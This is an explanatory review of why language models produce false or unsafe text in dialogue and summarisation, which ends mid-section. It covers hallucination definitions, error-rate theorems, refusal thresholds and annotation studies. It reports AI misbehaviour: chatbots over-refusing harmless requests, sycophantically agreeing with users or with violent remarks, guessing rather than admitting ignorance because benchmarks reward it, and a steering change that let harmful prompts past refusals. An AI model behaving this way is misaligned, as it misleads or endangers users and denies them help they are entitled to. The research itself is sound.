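# Why Safe and Truthful Text Generation Is Hard: Causes and Trade-offs in Dialogue and Summarisation

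## What safe and truthful mean in dialogue and in summarising

In text generation, a computer program produces written language. Two common uses are dialogue, in which a chatbot answers a person turn by turn, and summarisation, in which a program shortens a document and keeps what matters in it. Programs called large language models now do both. Their output is fluent, but some of it is false or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. According to the report, present techniques make such failures rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes uses.

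Making generated text safer or more truthful tends to have side effects. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones, and a summariser that sticks closely to its source will repeat the source's mistakes. Some of these conflicts follow from what "safe" and "truthful" mean, so no engineering will remove them, while others come from a particular training method and go away when somebody finds a better one. Telling the two kinds apart requires definitions of both terms and a rough idea of how models generate text.

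### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "Babies under one should not eat", a model might put 40 per cent on "honey", 5 per cent on "salt" and tiny amounts on thousands of other words. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

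P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence that resembles many sentences in the training text can get a higher probability than a true sentence that resembles few.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its weights (internal settings) so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, traces part of the problem to this stage, because the objective rewards prediction and the model learns from errors and fiction along with everything else, with no explicit mechanism for separating them.

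Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which are conversations for a chatbot and documents paired with summaries for a summariser. Like the earlier training, it raises the probability of the example text word by word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) noted in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the document.

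In preference training, raters (people or other programs) compare several replies to the same prompt, which is the text the model receives. Developers then adjust the model's weights towards the kind of reply the raters prefer. Raters may prefer careful replies, but if they prefer flattering ones, the training produces sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

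Decoding is the procedure that picks words from the model's probabilities. The simplest version always takes the most likely word, while others draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can change the decoding without retraining the model, so it is an easy place to try a fix. They can also use the probabilities to check whether a model's confidence is reliable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability are right.

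### What each task gives the model to work from

A summariser has the document in its prompt, and anyone who doubts the summary can compare the two. The typical risk in summarising comes from abstractiveness, the degree to which a summary rewords its source instead of copying it, because each rewording can introduce an error.

A chatbot often has only what it learned in training and the conversation so far to draw on. Sometimes developers also supply a text to base each reply on, which is called grounded dialogue. Even then, the user's messages reflect their beliefs, moods and hopes about the answer, and every word affects the probabilities of the reply. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, found that researchers tolerate unsupported content more readily in dialogue than in summaries, since a conversation also has to engage the user,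 and a chatbot that only restated a reference text would be accurate but very dull.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the source text supplied, whether or not that source is true. Factuality means that the output agrees with the world, whether or not a source supports it. Ji and colleagues took this distinction from Maynez and colleagues, but it is not universal. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, uses "factuality" to include agreement with the patient's record. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, measures the two separately. It splits each summary into single claims, then checks claims that restate the research abstract against the abstract, and claims that add background against PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

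Hallucination is generated content that is false or that the given source does not support. Researchers distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, but the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when a summary of the same article mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine that are not in the article.

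An addition of this sort can be true. Maynez and colleagues had a model summarise an article about a London mayoral election. The article never mentioned the year, but the model correctly added "2016", a detail that was factual but unfaithful to the article. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, but conceded that the field had no consensus. The practical argument against allowing them is that a reader who has only the document cannot tell a true addition from an invented one.

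When the prompt contains no document, the definitions have to be extended. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, proposed measuring extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. On their account, if a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris games which city last hosted the Summer Olympics, and it answers "Tokyo", it is wrong but has not hallucinated. If a document in the prompt says the 2024 games were in Cape Town and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but is an intrinsic hallucination. This scheme avoids having to settle what is true in the world. But outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, and Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia.

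Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, tried to cover all of this with one definition. An evaluator names a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. Suppose the prompt includes the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. Whether that reply is a hallucination depends on whether the prompt or the real world takes priority. The definition makes evaluators state their assumptions, but it does not fully cover the older usage. If the model adds a claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts, the claim is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination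 unless the evaluator also specifies that anything missing from the document is false.

### Three ways for a chatbot to be unsafe

As a loose working definition, safe text does not harm the reader or others, or give material help to someone who intends harm. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, called the notion of safety "ill-defined" because what counts as safe language varies between cultures and people and changes over time. They nevertheless set out three kinds of failure, and the division remains useful.

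In the instigator effect, the chatbot starts the harmful talk. The standard case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched and then shut down in March 2016 because it produced offensive language. Harm can also depend on the audience. In another example, a chatbot read out a news item saying that Santa Claus was dead, which is harmful only if a child is listening.

The yea-sayer effect occurs when a chatbot agrees with harmful talk that the user started. Even a harmless phrase like "I agree with you!" becomes offensive as a reply to a hateful remark. *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who applauds a man for resorting to violence and a chatbot that replies that it agrees and would like to see it happen. A filter that checks each reply without the message before it will miss much of this.

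The impostor effect arises when a chatbot gives unsafe advice while answering as though it were an expert or an emergency service. Dinan and colleagues cite a test in which a participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that he was taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks he could have that evening. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for ten o'clock, and he concluded that he could drink until then. The researchers who ran the test rated the potential harm as death. Siri had made no false medical claim, so a factuality check would not have flagged its reply.

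A chatbot can also decline to answer, for two reasons that users easily confuse. Abstention is declining because the system lacks the knowledge to answer, while refusal is declining because it classifies the request as harmful. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request.

When a summary contains harmful material, that material usually comes from the source document. OpenAI has a rule for such cases in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the version that thezvi summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model may not generate certain restricted material, such as dangerous information, but may transform it when the user supplies it. Summarising is a kind of transformation, so a summariser may produce some text that a chatbot answering from its weights may not.

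### One false tip in both tasks

Suppose an article on caring for a baby with a cold gives mostly sound advice: keep the air moist, feed the baby more often, and see a doctor if breathing becomes difficult. But one sentence says that a teaspoon of honey for a night-time cough is safe from birth. That is false and dangerous, because honey can carry spores that cause botulism, a paralysing illness, in children under one.

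A tired parent asks for a summary. The summariser has at least four options.

| Treatment of the tip | Faithful to the article? | Factual? | Safe for a parent who acts on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat it: "Honey is safe from birth." | Yes | No | No |
| Attribute it: "According to the article, honey is safe from birth." | Yes | Yes, as a report of the article | Doubtful |
| Correct it: "Honey is unsafe before the first birthday." | No | Yes | Yes |
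| Leave it out | Yes, but incomplete | Yes | Yes, unless the parent also reads the article |

Automatic faithfulness checkers would pass the first version. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, has a checking prompt that forbids the use of clinical knowledge and common sense and makes the document the only source of truth. Under the prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of faithfulness judgements, a sentence passes only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, so the correction fails. Both prompts measure faithfulness correctly, because a faithful summary is one that the document supports. The labelling scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) assumes that the document and world knowledge never contradict each other, so it doesn't cover the honey sentence.

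Any check limited to the sentences in the summary will miss the fourth version. *CARE* penalises omissions, but only when the missing item is a turning point that changes the clinical meaning.

Attribution turns a claim about honey into a claim about what an article says, which is both faithful and factual. The two properties therefore conflict only when a summary makes an unattributed claim about something its source gets wrong. An attributed summary can still be unsafe, because a parent skimming it may take the report for a recommendation. Adding "doctors advise against this" would address the danger but would strictly be an extrinsic hallucination. Someone has to choose between safety and strict faithfulness, and Bang and colleagues would have that choice depend on the application.

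The same parent might instead ask a chatbot whether honey will help a six-week-old's cough. If the article is in the prompt, the model has the same four options. If it is not, the training data may still have included both the tip and the warning, and the model's probabilities would then reflect both. Repeating the tip is an instance of the impostor effect. Declining to discuss medicine avoids the falsehood but withholds the warning this parent needs. If the parent then says that her own mother gave her honey as a baby and she turned out fine, and asks the chatbot to tell her it is all right, agreeing would be sycophantic as well as false. A summariser, given a document and a plain instruction, seldom receives such a plea.

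### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Suppose a summariser handles 100 health articles, each with one tip, and 90 of the tips are sound and 10 are dangerous. It gives every tip a risk score and drops those above a threshold. In this invented example, a lenient threshold drops 5 dangerous tips and 5 sound ones, while a strict threshold drops 9 dangerous tips and 40 sound ones. The strict threshold makes the summaries safer but less complete. A method's trade-off curve shows the highest level of one property it can reach at each level of the other, and changing the threshold moves the system along this curve.

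A summariser with better medical knowledge might drop 9 dangerous tips and only 5 sound ones. No threshold on the old scores gave that result, so the curve itself has shifted. Tuning alone can also improve both properties if the system was badly tuned and therefore not on its curve, but that is not a breakthrough because the curve stays the same.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*. They turned up a single setting that steered a model's internal activity away from false answers. Over most of the range, the model's truthfulness score rose, but so did the share of harmful prompts that got past its refusals. The model moved along a trade-off curve, gaining truthfulness while losing safety. To try to shift the curve, they then proposed a training method that protects the internal features behind refusal while the model learns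 other things.

A trade-off curve measured with one method shows the limits of that method. Calling the trade-off forced is a much stronger claim, because it means that no method could do better. In the honey example, the conflict between faithfulness and factuality is forced for an unattributed sentence, because it follows from the definitions of the two terms. The loss of 40 sound tips to a strict threshold results from how the tips were scored, so it doesn't show that the trade-off is forced.

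### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a proof can establish that a trade-off is unavoidable, because a proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. The remaining question is whether real chatbots and summarisers meet those assumptions.

An annotation study measures how often texts go wrong by having people mark faults according to written rules. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one from a journalist, and had three trained annotators judge each summary against its article. The results show how often faults occurred for those models on those articles, but give no direct evidence about causes. They are also only as reliable as the annotators' agreement. In *ReLay*, pairs of medical annotators agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim for 86 to 90 per cent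 of claims, but agreement on whether a summary reinforced bias against a group ranged from 40 to 100 per cent between pairs. Both checks covered small subsets, but they suggest that labels for harm may be less reliable than labels for support.

Establishing a cause requires an experiment in which researchers change one thing, such as the training data or the decoding, and keep everything else the same. If accuracy then falls, the change caused the drop in that model and with that method. Another method might not have the same effect.

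Comparisons across many finished models test whether two properties go together in practice. The models differ in size, data and training, so a correlation between, say, safety and accuracy has many possible explanations. But if one model beats another on both properties, the weaker model had not reached any universal limit. Experiments and comparisons both rely on tests, and Dinan and colleagues point out that tests can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", where results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

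A single incident, such as Tay, is enough to show that a failure can happen with real users, in conditions the testers may never have imagined. We can't estimate from incidents how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Often the only account of the cause comes from the company that built the system.

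## What theory says about false statements and refusals

The main mathematical result on false statements concerns base models, which are language models that have only been pretrained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model that fits its training text well will still generate certain kinds of error, even if that text contains none. The proof compares generating statements with the apparently easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Generating only valid statements also involves this judgement, because the model has to avoid every invalid alternative. If validity is hard to judge, the model will also generate errors, and the proof gives a minimum rate for them.

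### From judging statements to writing them

The proof divides a set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements. Kalai and colleagues then define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to label each statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements are valid and appear with the same relative frequencies as in the source of the training text. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

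Any language model can take this test. The model assigns a probability to every statement, so we can look that probability up and label the statement valid if it is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Everything else gets the label "error". The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate when it writes, which is the total probability it gives to statements in E.
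- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly when we use it as a classifier.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so here the ratio is about 0.3 per cent.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the 1/|E| threshold and add up the probability the model gives them. δ is the gap between that total and the frequency of the same statements in the source of the training text.

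The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. The first is labelling an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so mislabelling one adds that much to err_iiv. But the classifier labels an error as valid only if the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|, so the same error adds at least twice as much to err.

Second, the classifier can label a valid statement as an error because the model gave it too little probability. Suppose such statements make up a share s of the source text, and therefore s/2 of the test. If the model is calibrated to within δ, it must put at least s − δ of its probability on statements below the threshold. Very little of that can be on valid statements, at most |V|/|E| in total, since there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each. The rest must be assigned to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

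An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. A model has to state birthdays for 1,000 people about whom it has no information, so it gives each of the 365,000 possible claims a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier labels every claim an error and misclassifies all the valid items, which make up half the test. No claim lies above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

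The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave the above-threshold statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up together would make the training text more probable. Pretraining adjusts the model to make that text more probable, so a well-trained model should have no such improvement left to make. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains on rewards.

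### Facts that appear once in the training text

The theorem generalises an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which concerns arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has not seen such a fact cannot infer it from others. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model states falsehoods of this type at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

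The reason is that, as Alan Turing observed, the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many items have appeared only once, the sample has probably missed many others. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. The model can memorise every date it has seen, even those it saw only once, but it can only guess the other birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

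For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues give a version that includes prompts and "I don't know" answers. With at least 99 per cent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that answer a question found only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The third term can lower the guaranteed minimum considerably. With sr at 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19 per cent for a billion examples but less than 8 per cent for a million. The paper also describes a calibrated model that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest, whose error rate is close to sr. So no one could prove a much higher minimum for facts of this kind.

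The same reasoning implies that pretraining does not force every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear many times, in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs. The statistical argument therefore does not explain why models were notorious for inventing references, and there must be some other cause, such as limited capacity. The argument does not explain arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

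The theorem still allows a finished system to make no false statements. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and declines everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to such systems because they are badly calibrated in its sense, meaning that they no longer imitate how often people state facts in ordinary text. Predicting text well does conflict with stating only truths, but a developer can reduce the falsehoods by giving up some predictive accuracy after pretraining.

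Some base-model errors also come from limitations that better models don't have. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so the error came from the model rather than the data.

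### Covering more of the truth without adding errors

A model that only says "I don't know" is useless. A separate line of theory studies how much a model can say before errors become unavoidable. *Innovation* (2026) gives a framework in which any model that assigns some probability to statements beyond its observed data must also generate falsehoods, at a rate proportional to that probability. The paper also shows that, under some of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, their lower bound on the error rate no longer implies any errors once the training corpus is large enough. This might suggest that sufficient data could bring the error rate to zero. The newer bound does not weaken in this way as the corpus grows.

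Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied language generation as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a "language", which can be any infinite set of strings, from a list. We can think of the language as the set of valid statements. The adversary reveals its strings one by one, and after each the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language. Nobody tells the algorithm whether it was right. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that for many lists no algorithm can reliably identify the adversary's choice. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every list whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes.

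Their algorithm achieves this by narrowing the range of strings it produces. Suppose the list contains two languages, one with all strings and the other with only strings of even length, and the adversary has revealed only even-length strings so far. Another even-length string is safe in either case, but if the true language is the larger one, the algorithm is leaving out every string of odd length. With an infinite list, this narrowing may continue forever and leave the algorithm producing only a tiny part of the language. Machine-learning researchers call such a loss of variety mode collapse.

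In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that an algorithm cannot avoid all invalid strings and still be able to produce every valid one it has not seen. This holds for any list of languages on which Gold and Angluin's problem is unsolvable and any generator that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do. If such a generator could do both, we could check which strings it was able to produce, compare them with the languages on the list and identify the adversary's choice, which is impossible. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help, at least if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

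Covering only part of the language is much easier. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found an algorithm that makes only finitely many mistakes and still covers a positive share of the language. They later raised the guaranteed share to one half, which is the best possible in general, since the adversary can claim about half the strings first even if the algorithm knows the language.

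An algorithm can cover half of a language overall and still leave large gaps, for example around a topic or a style, so Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, measured coverage within every sufficiently large region. For some lists of possible languages, no algorithm can guarantee any positive share by this measure. If strings differ along two or more dimensions, an algorithm that covers one language as well as possible may have to do worse on another, so its designer must decide which possible languages matter most.

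Allowing some errors does not always let an algorithm cover more of a language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies algorithms that may keep making mistakes forever, at a limited rate. This makes generation possible for some collections of languages for which it was previously impossible, all of them uncountable, meaning too large to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the paper also constructs a collection in which an algorithm can avoid errors only by covering a vanishing share of the language, and no error rate, however high, raises that share above zero.

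These proofs apply to algorithms that see only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that full coverage without errors becomes possible, for every list that can be numbered, if the algorithm also sees labelled examples of invalid strings. Preference training gives chatbots something similar when raters mark a reply as worse. The impossibility result therefore does not apply directly to a finished chatbot, although preference training does not supply the unlimited and perfectly reliable labels that Kalavasis and colleagues assume. A useful chatbot also does not need to be able to produce every true statement.

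### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, we need another explanation for why finished chatbots still guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Giving the model a search tool doesn't change this, because the model still gains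 by guessing when the search finds nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a rubric that might score "I don't know" below a reasonable answer containing a falsehood.

They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

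p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two-thirds.) A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6 points, so it should abstain, and at exactly 75 per cent the two choices are equal. Setting t to zero gives back the ordinary right-or-wrong test.

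The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing correctly on each of the remaining 40. One model abstains on those 40, while the other always guesses.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
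| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |

Kalai and colleagues also want every question to state the threshold in its instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily does better under a low penalty and one that often abstains does better under a high penalty, so no single model is best under every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Part of the trade-off between answering often and answering correctly therefore comes from not telling the model how cautious to be.

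The derivation shows what a model trained to maximise its score would learn to do, but not how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from these tests. Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with such penalties produces models that abstain at the right moments.

### Refusal as a threshold problem

Deciding whether to refuse a request involves a similar calculation. Let q be the probability that the request is harmful, H the damage done by answering a harmful request, and C the damage done by refusing a harmless one. Answering does q × H damage on average and refusing does (1 − q) × C, so refusing is better when q is greater than C/(C + H). A developer who thinks a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal should refuse any request with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. Many of those requests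 will be harmless, so even a reasonable policy will cause some over-refusal when it is uncertain which requests are harmful.

Because harmful requests are rare, harmless requests can make up most of those refused. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages (0.1 per cent) are harmful, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 990 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 per cent of refusals hit harmless requests, even though 99 per cent of harmless messages get through. If 10 per cent of the messages were harmful, only about 8 per cent of the same detector's refusals would hit harmless requests.

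The developer can raise the threshold so that the detector flags only clearer cases, or build a better detector. The table compares the two options, again with invented figures.

| Detector | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages refused | Share of refusals that hit harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Original with a higher threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 53% |
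| Better detector: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 50% |

Raising the threshold only moves the system along its trade-off curve. The system refuses about 9,000 fewer harmless users but misses 90 more harmful messages. The better detector shifts the curve, so it avoids the same refusals without missing more harmful messages.

This kind of improvement has a limit if the detector sees only the text. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in identical words, and no detector can tell them apart without information about who is asking or why. Kalai and colleagues leave such hidden context out of their model of errors.

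### When the facts are in the prompt

The bound based on facts seen only once in training assumes that the model lacks the information it needs. A summariser usually has that information in the document. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical argument that unfaithful summaries must occur. If a checker can compare a summary with its source, it can filter out the faulty ones. They note that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 reduced this type of error more than it reduced false statements from memory.

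The general Is-It-Valid theorem allows for prompts, so it still covers a base model that summarises. But if the validity of a summary is easy to judge from the document, err_iiv is small and the bound implies that few errors, if any, are unavoidable. Both arguments concern faithfulness, so a summariser could still repeat the article's false tip about honey. If it adds background from memory, like the election year in the example from Maynez and colleagues, the once-seen-facts problem applies again to that addition.

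Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how much it helps to include the facts in the prompt. They suspected that models sometimes answer wrongly despite having learned the relevant facts, because a stronger association from training overrides them. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar candidates, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They tested four families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek), each at two levels of reasoning effort and without web search. When the prompt gave only the two candidates' names with the question, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of cases. When it also included profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to between 0 and 3.4 per cent, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

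Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors in the names-only version. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort answered both questions correctly for 76 per cent of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those. Depending on the configuration, 36 to 80 per cent of wrong choices were on items where the model had answered both questions correctly. More reasoning effort cut Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent, but Gemini's rose slightly.

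Hu and colleagues' explanation for these failures is less secure than their measurements. They prove that the more frequent association wins, but only by assuming, to keep the mathematics manageable, that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of the idea, that models pick the more famous scientist. They suggest that the misleading associations link particular people to particular awards, institutions or fields, but they could not inspect the training data or the models' internal workings to confirm this.

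They also tested whether software could detect the wrong answers, using a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each detector on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Detectors that relied on the model's internal activity or on signs of uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.66. A checker that compared the two candidates against their full profiles scored 0.99. This supports the argument that a system with a reliable source can filter out its errors, at least for short answers with two options.

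Models sometimes made mistakes even when the prompt contained the necessary information. In a second set of 500 questions, the prompt described an everyday situation and asked which of two actions to take. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini got 3.6 per cent of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit mistakes, so these rates do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Gemini also helped to write the scientist questions, so its low error rate on that set is hard to compare with the other models' rates. The everyday failures still matter for summarising, because no theorem about missing facts explains why a model fails to use information plainly stated in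 its prompt.

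## What annotators found in training data and outputs

The theorem about base models assumes error-free training text. Researchers who checked real training data found many of the faults that developers wanted to keep out of model outputs. In well-known datasets for news summaries and grounded dialogue, most of the human-written examples contained something their source did not support.

### Summaries that began as opening sentences

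Maynez and colleagues studied XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. Each summary is the introduction the journalist wrote for the article, and the rest of the article is the document. An introduction often gives a full name, a date or some background that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so many of the summaries contain details missing from their documents.

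The three annotators marked every word in a summary that the article did not support, and a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. Even by this strict rule, 76.9 per cent of the journalists' own summary sentences contained unsupported content. For the four models, which were trained on pairs of articles and journalists' sentences, the figure ranged from 73.1 to 79.3 per cent.

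The two kinds of hallucination probably have different causes. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 73.1 per cent of the journalists' sentences and 63.3 to 71.5 per cent of the models' summaries, as we would expect if the models had learned to produce them from their training data. Intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the article, appeared in 7.4 per cent of the journalists' sentences but 16.9 to 19.9 per cent of the models' summaries. The models' rate was more than twice as high, so imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

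Pretraining also made a difference. Two of the models had similar designs and trained on the same BBC articles, but only BERTS2S started from weights pretrained on general text. It hallucinated in 73.1 per cent of its summaries, compared with 79.3 per cent for the other model.

ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, did little to reveal unfaithful ones. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference, so a model gains nothing by leaving out an unsupported detail that the reference includes. Its correlation with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was below 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier that estimated whether the article implied the summary reached 0.43.

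XSum is an extreme case, so its rates do not describe summarising in general. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier check by Falke and colleagues, which found hallucinated content in 25 per cent of summaries from three systems.

### Additions that turn out to be true

Maynez and colleagues then asked whether the summaries with unsupported content were still true. Annotators looked for evidence in the article, on Wikipedia and through Google. BERTS2S did best, but all three annotators judged only about one in nine of its summaries with unsupported content to be true. The annotators did not check the journalists' sentences, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be factual, so the study cannot be used to compare how truthful people and models are.

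Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, judged each name, place, date and number separately and found a much larger share of additions to be true. They labelled the 2,838 such items in 800 summaries that BART, another pretrained model, generated from XSum articles. The articles supported 67.7 per cent. Another 15.5 per cent were unsupported but true, and 14.8 per cent were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. The remaining 2 per cent misrepresented something in the article.

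In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added title and first name were correct and would help a reader who did not know him.

The two studies are compatible because they count different things. If a summary adds one correct title and one wrong date, Maynez and colleagues would count the whole summary as false, while Cao and colleagues would record one true item and one false one. The studies also used different models.

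If about half of the additions are true, a filter that removes everything unsupported will remove about as much true information as false. To separate the two, Cao and colleagues hid each item in the summary and measured the probability a language model assigned to it, first without the article and then with it. A simple classifier that used both probabilities and whether the item appeared in the article judged factuality correctly for 91 per cent of items, compared with 81 per cent when checking only whether the item appeared in the article. The amount of useful background a summariser must give up for accuracy therefore depends partly on the quality of the filter.

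### Good conversation as bad training data

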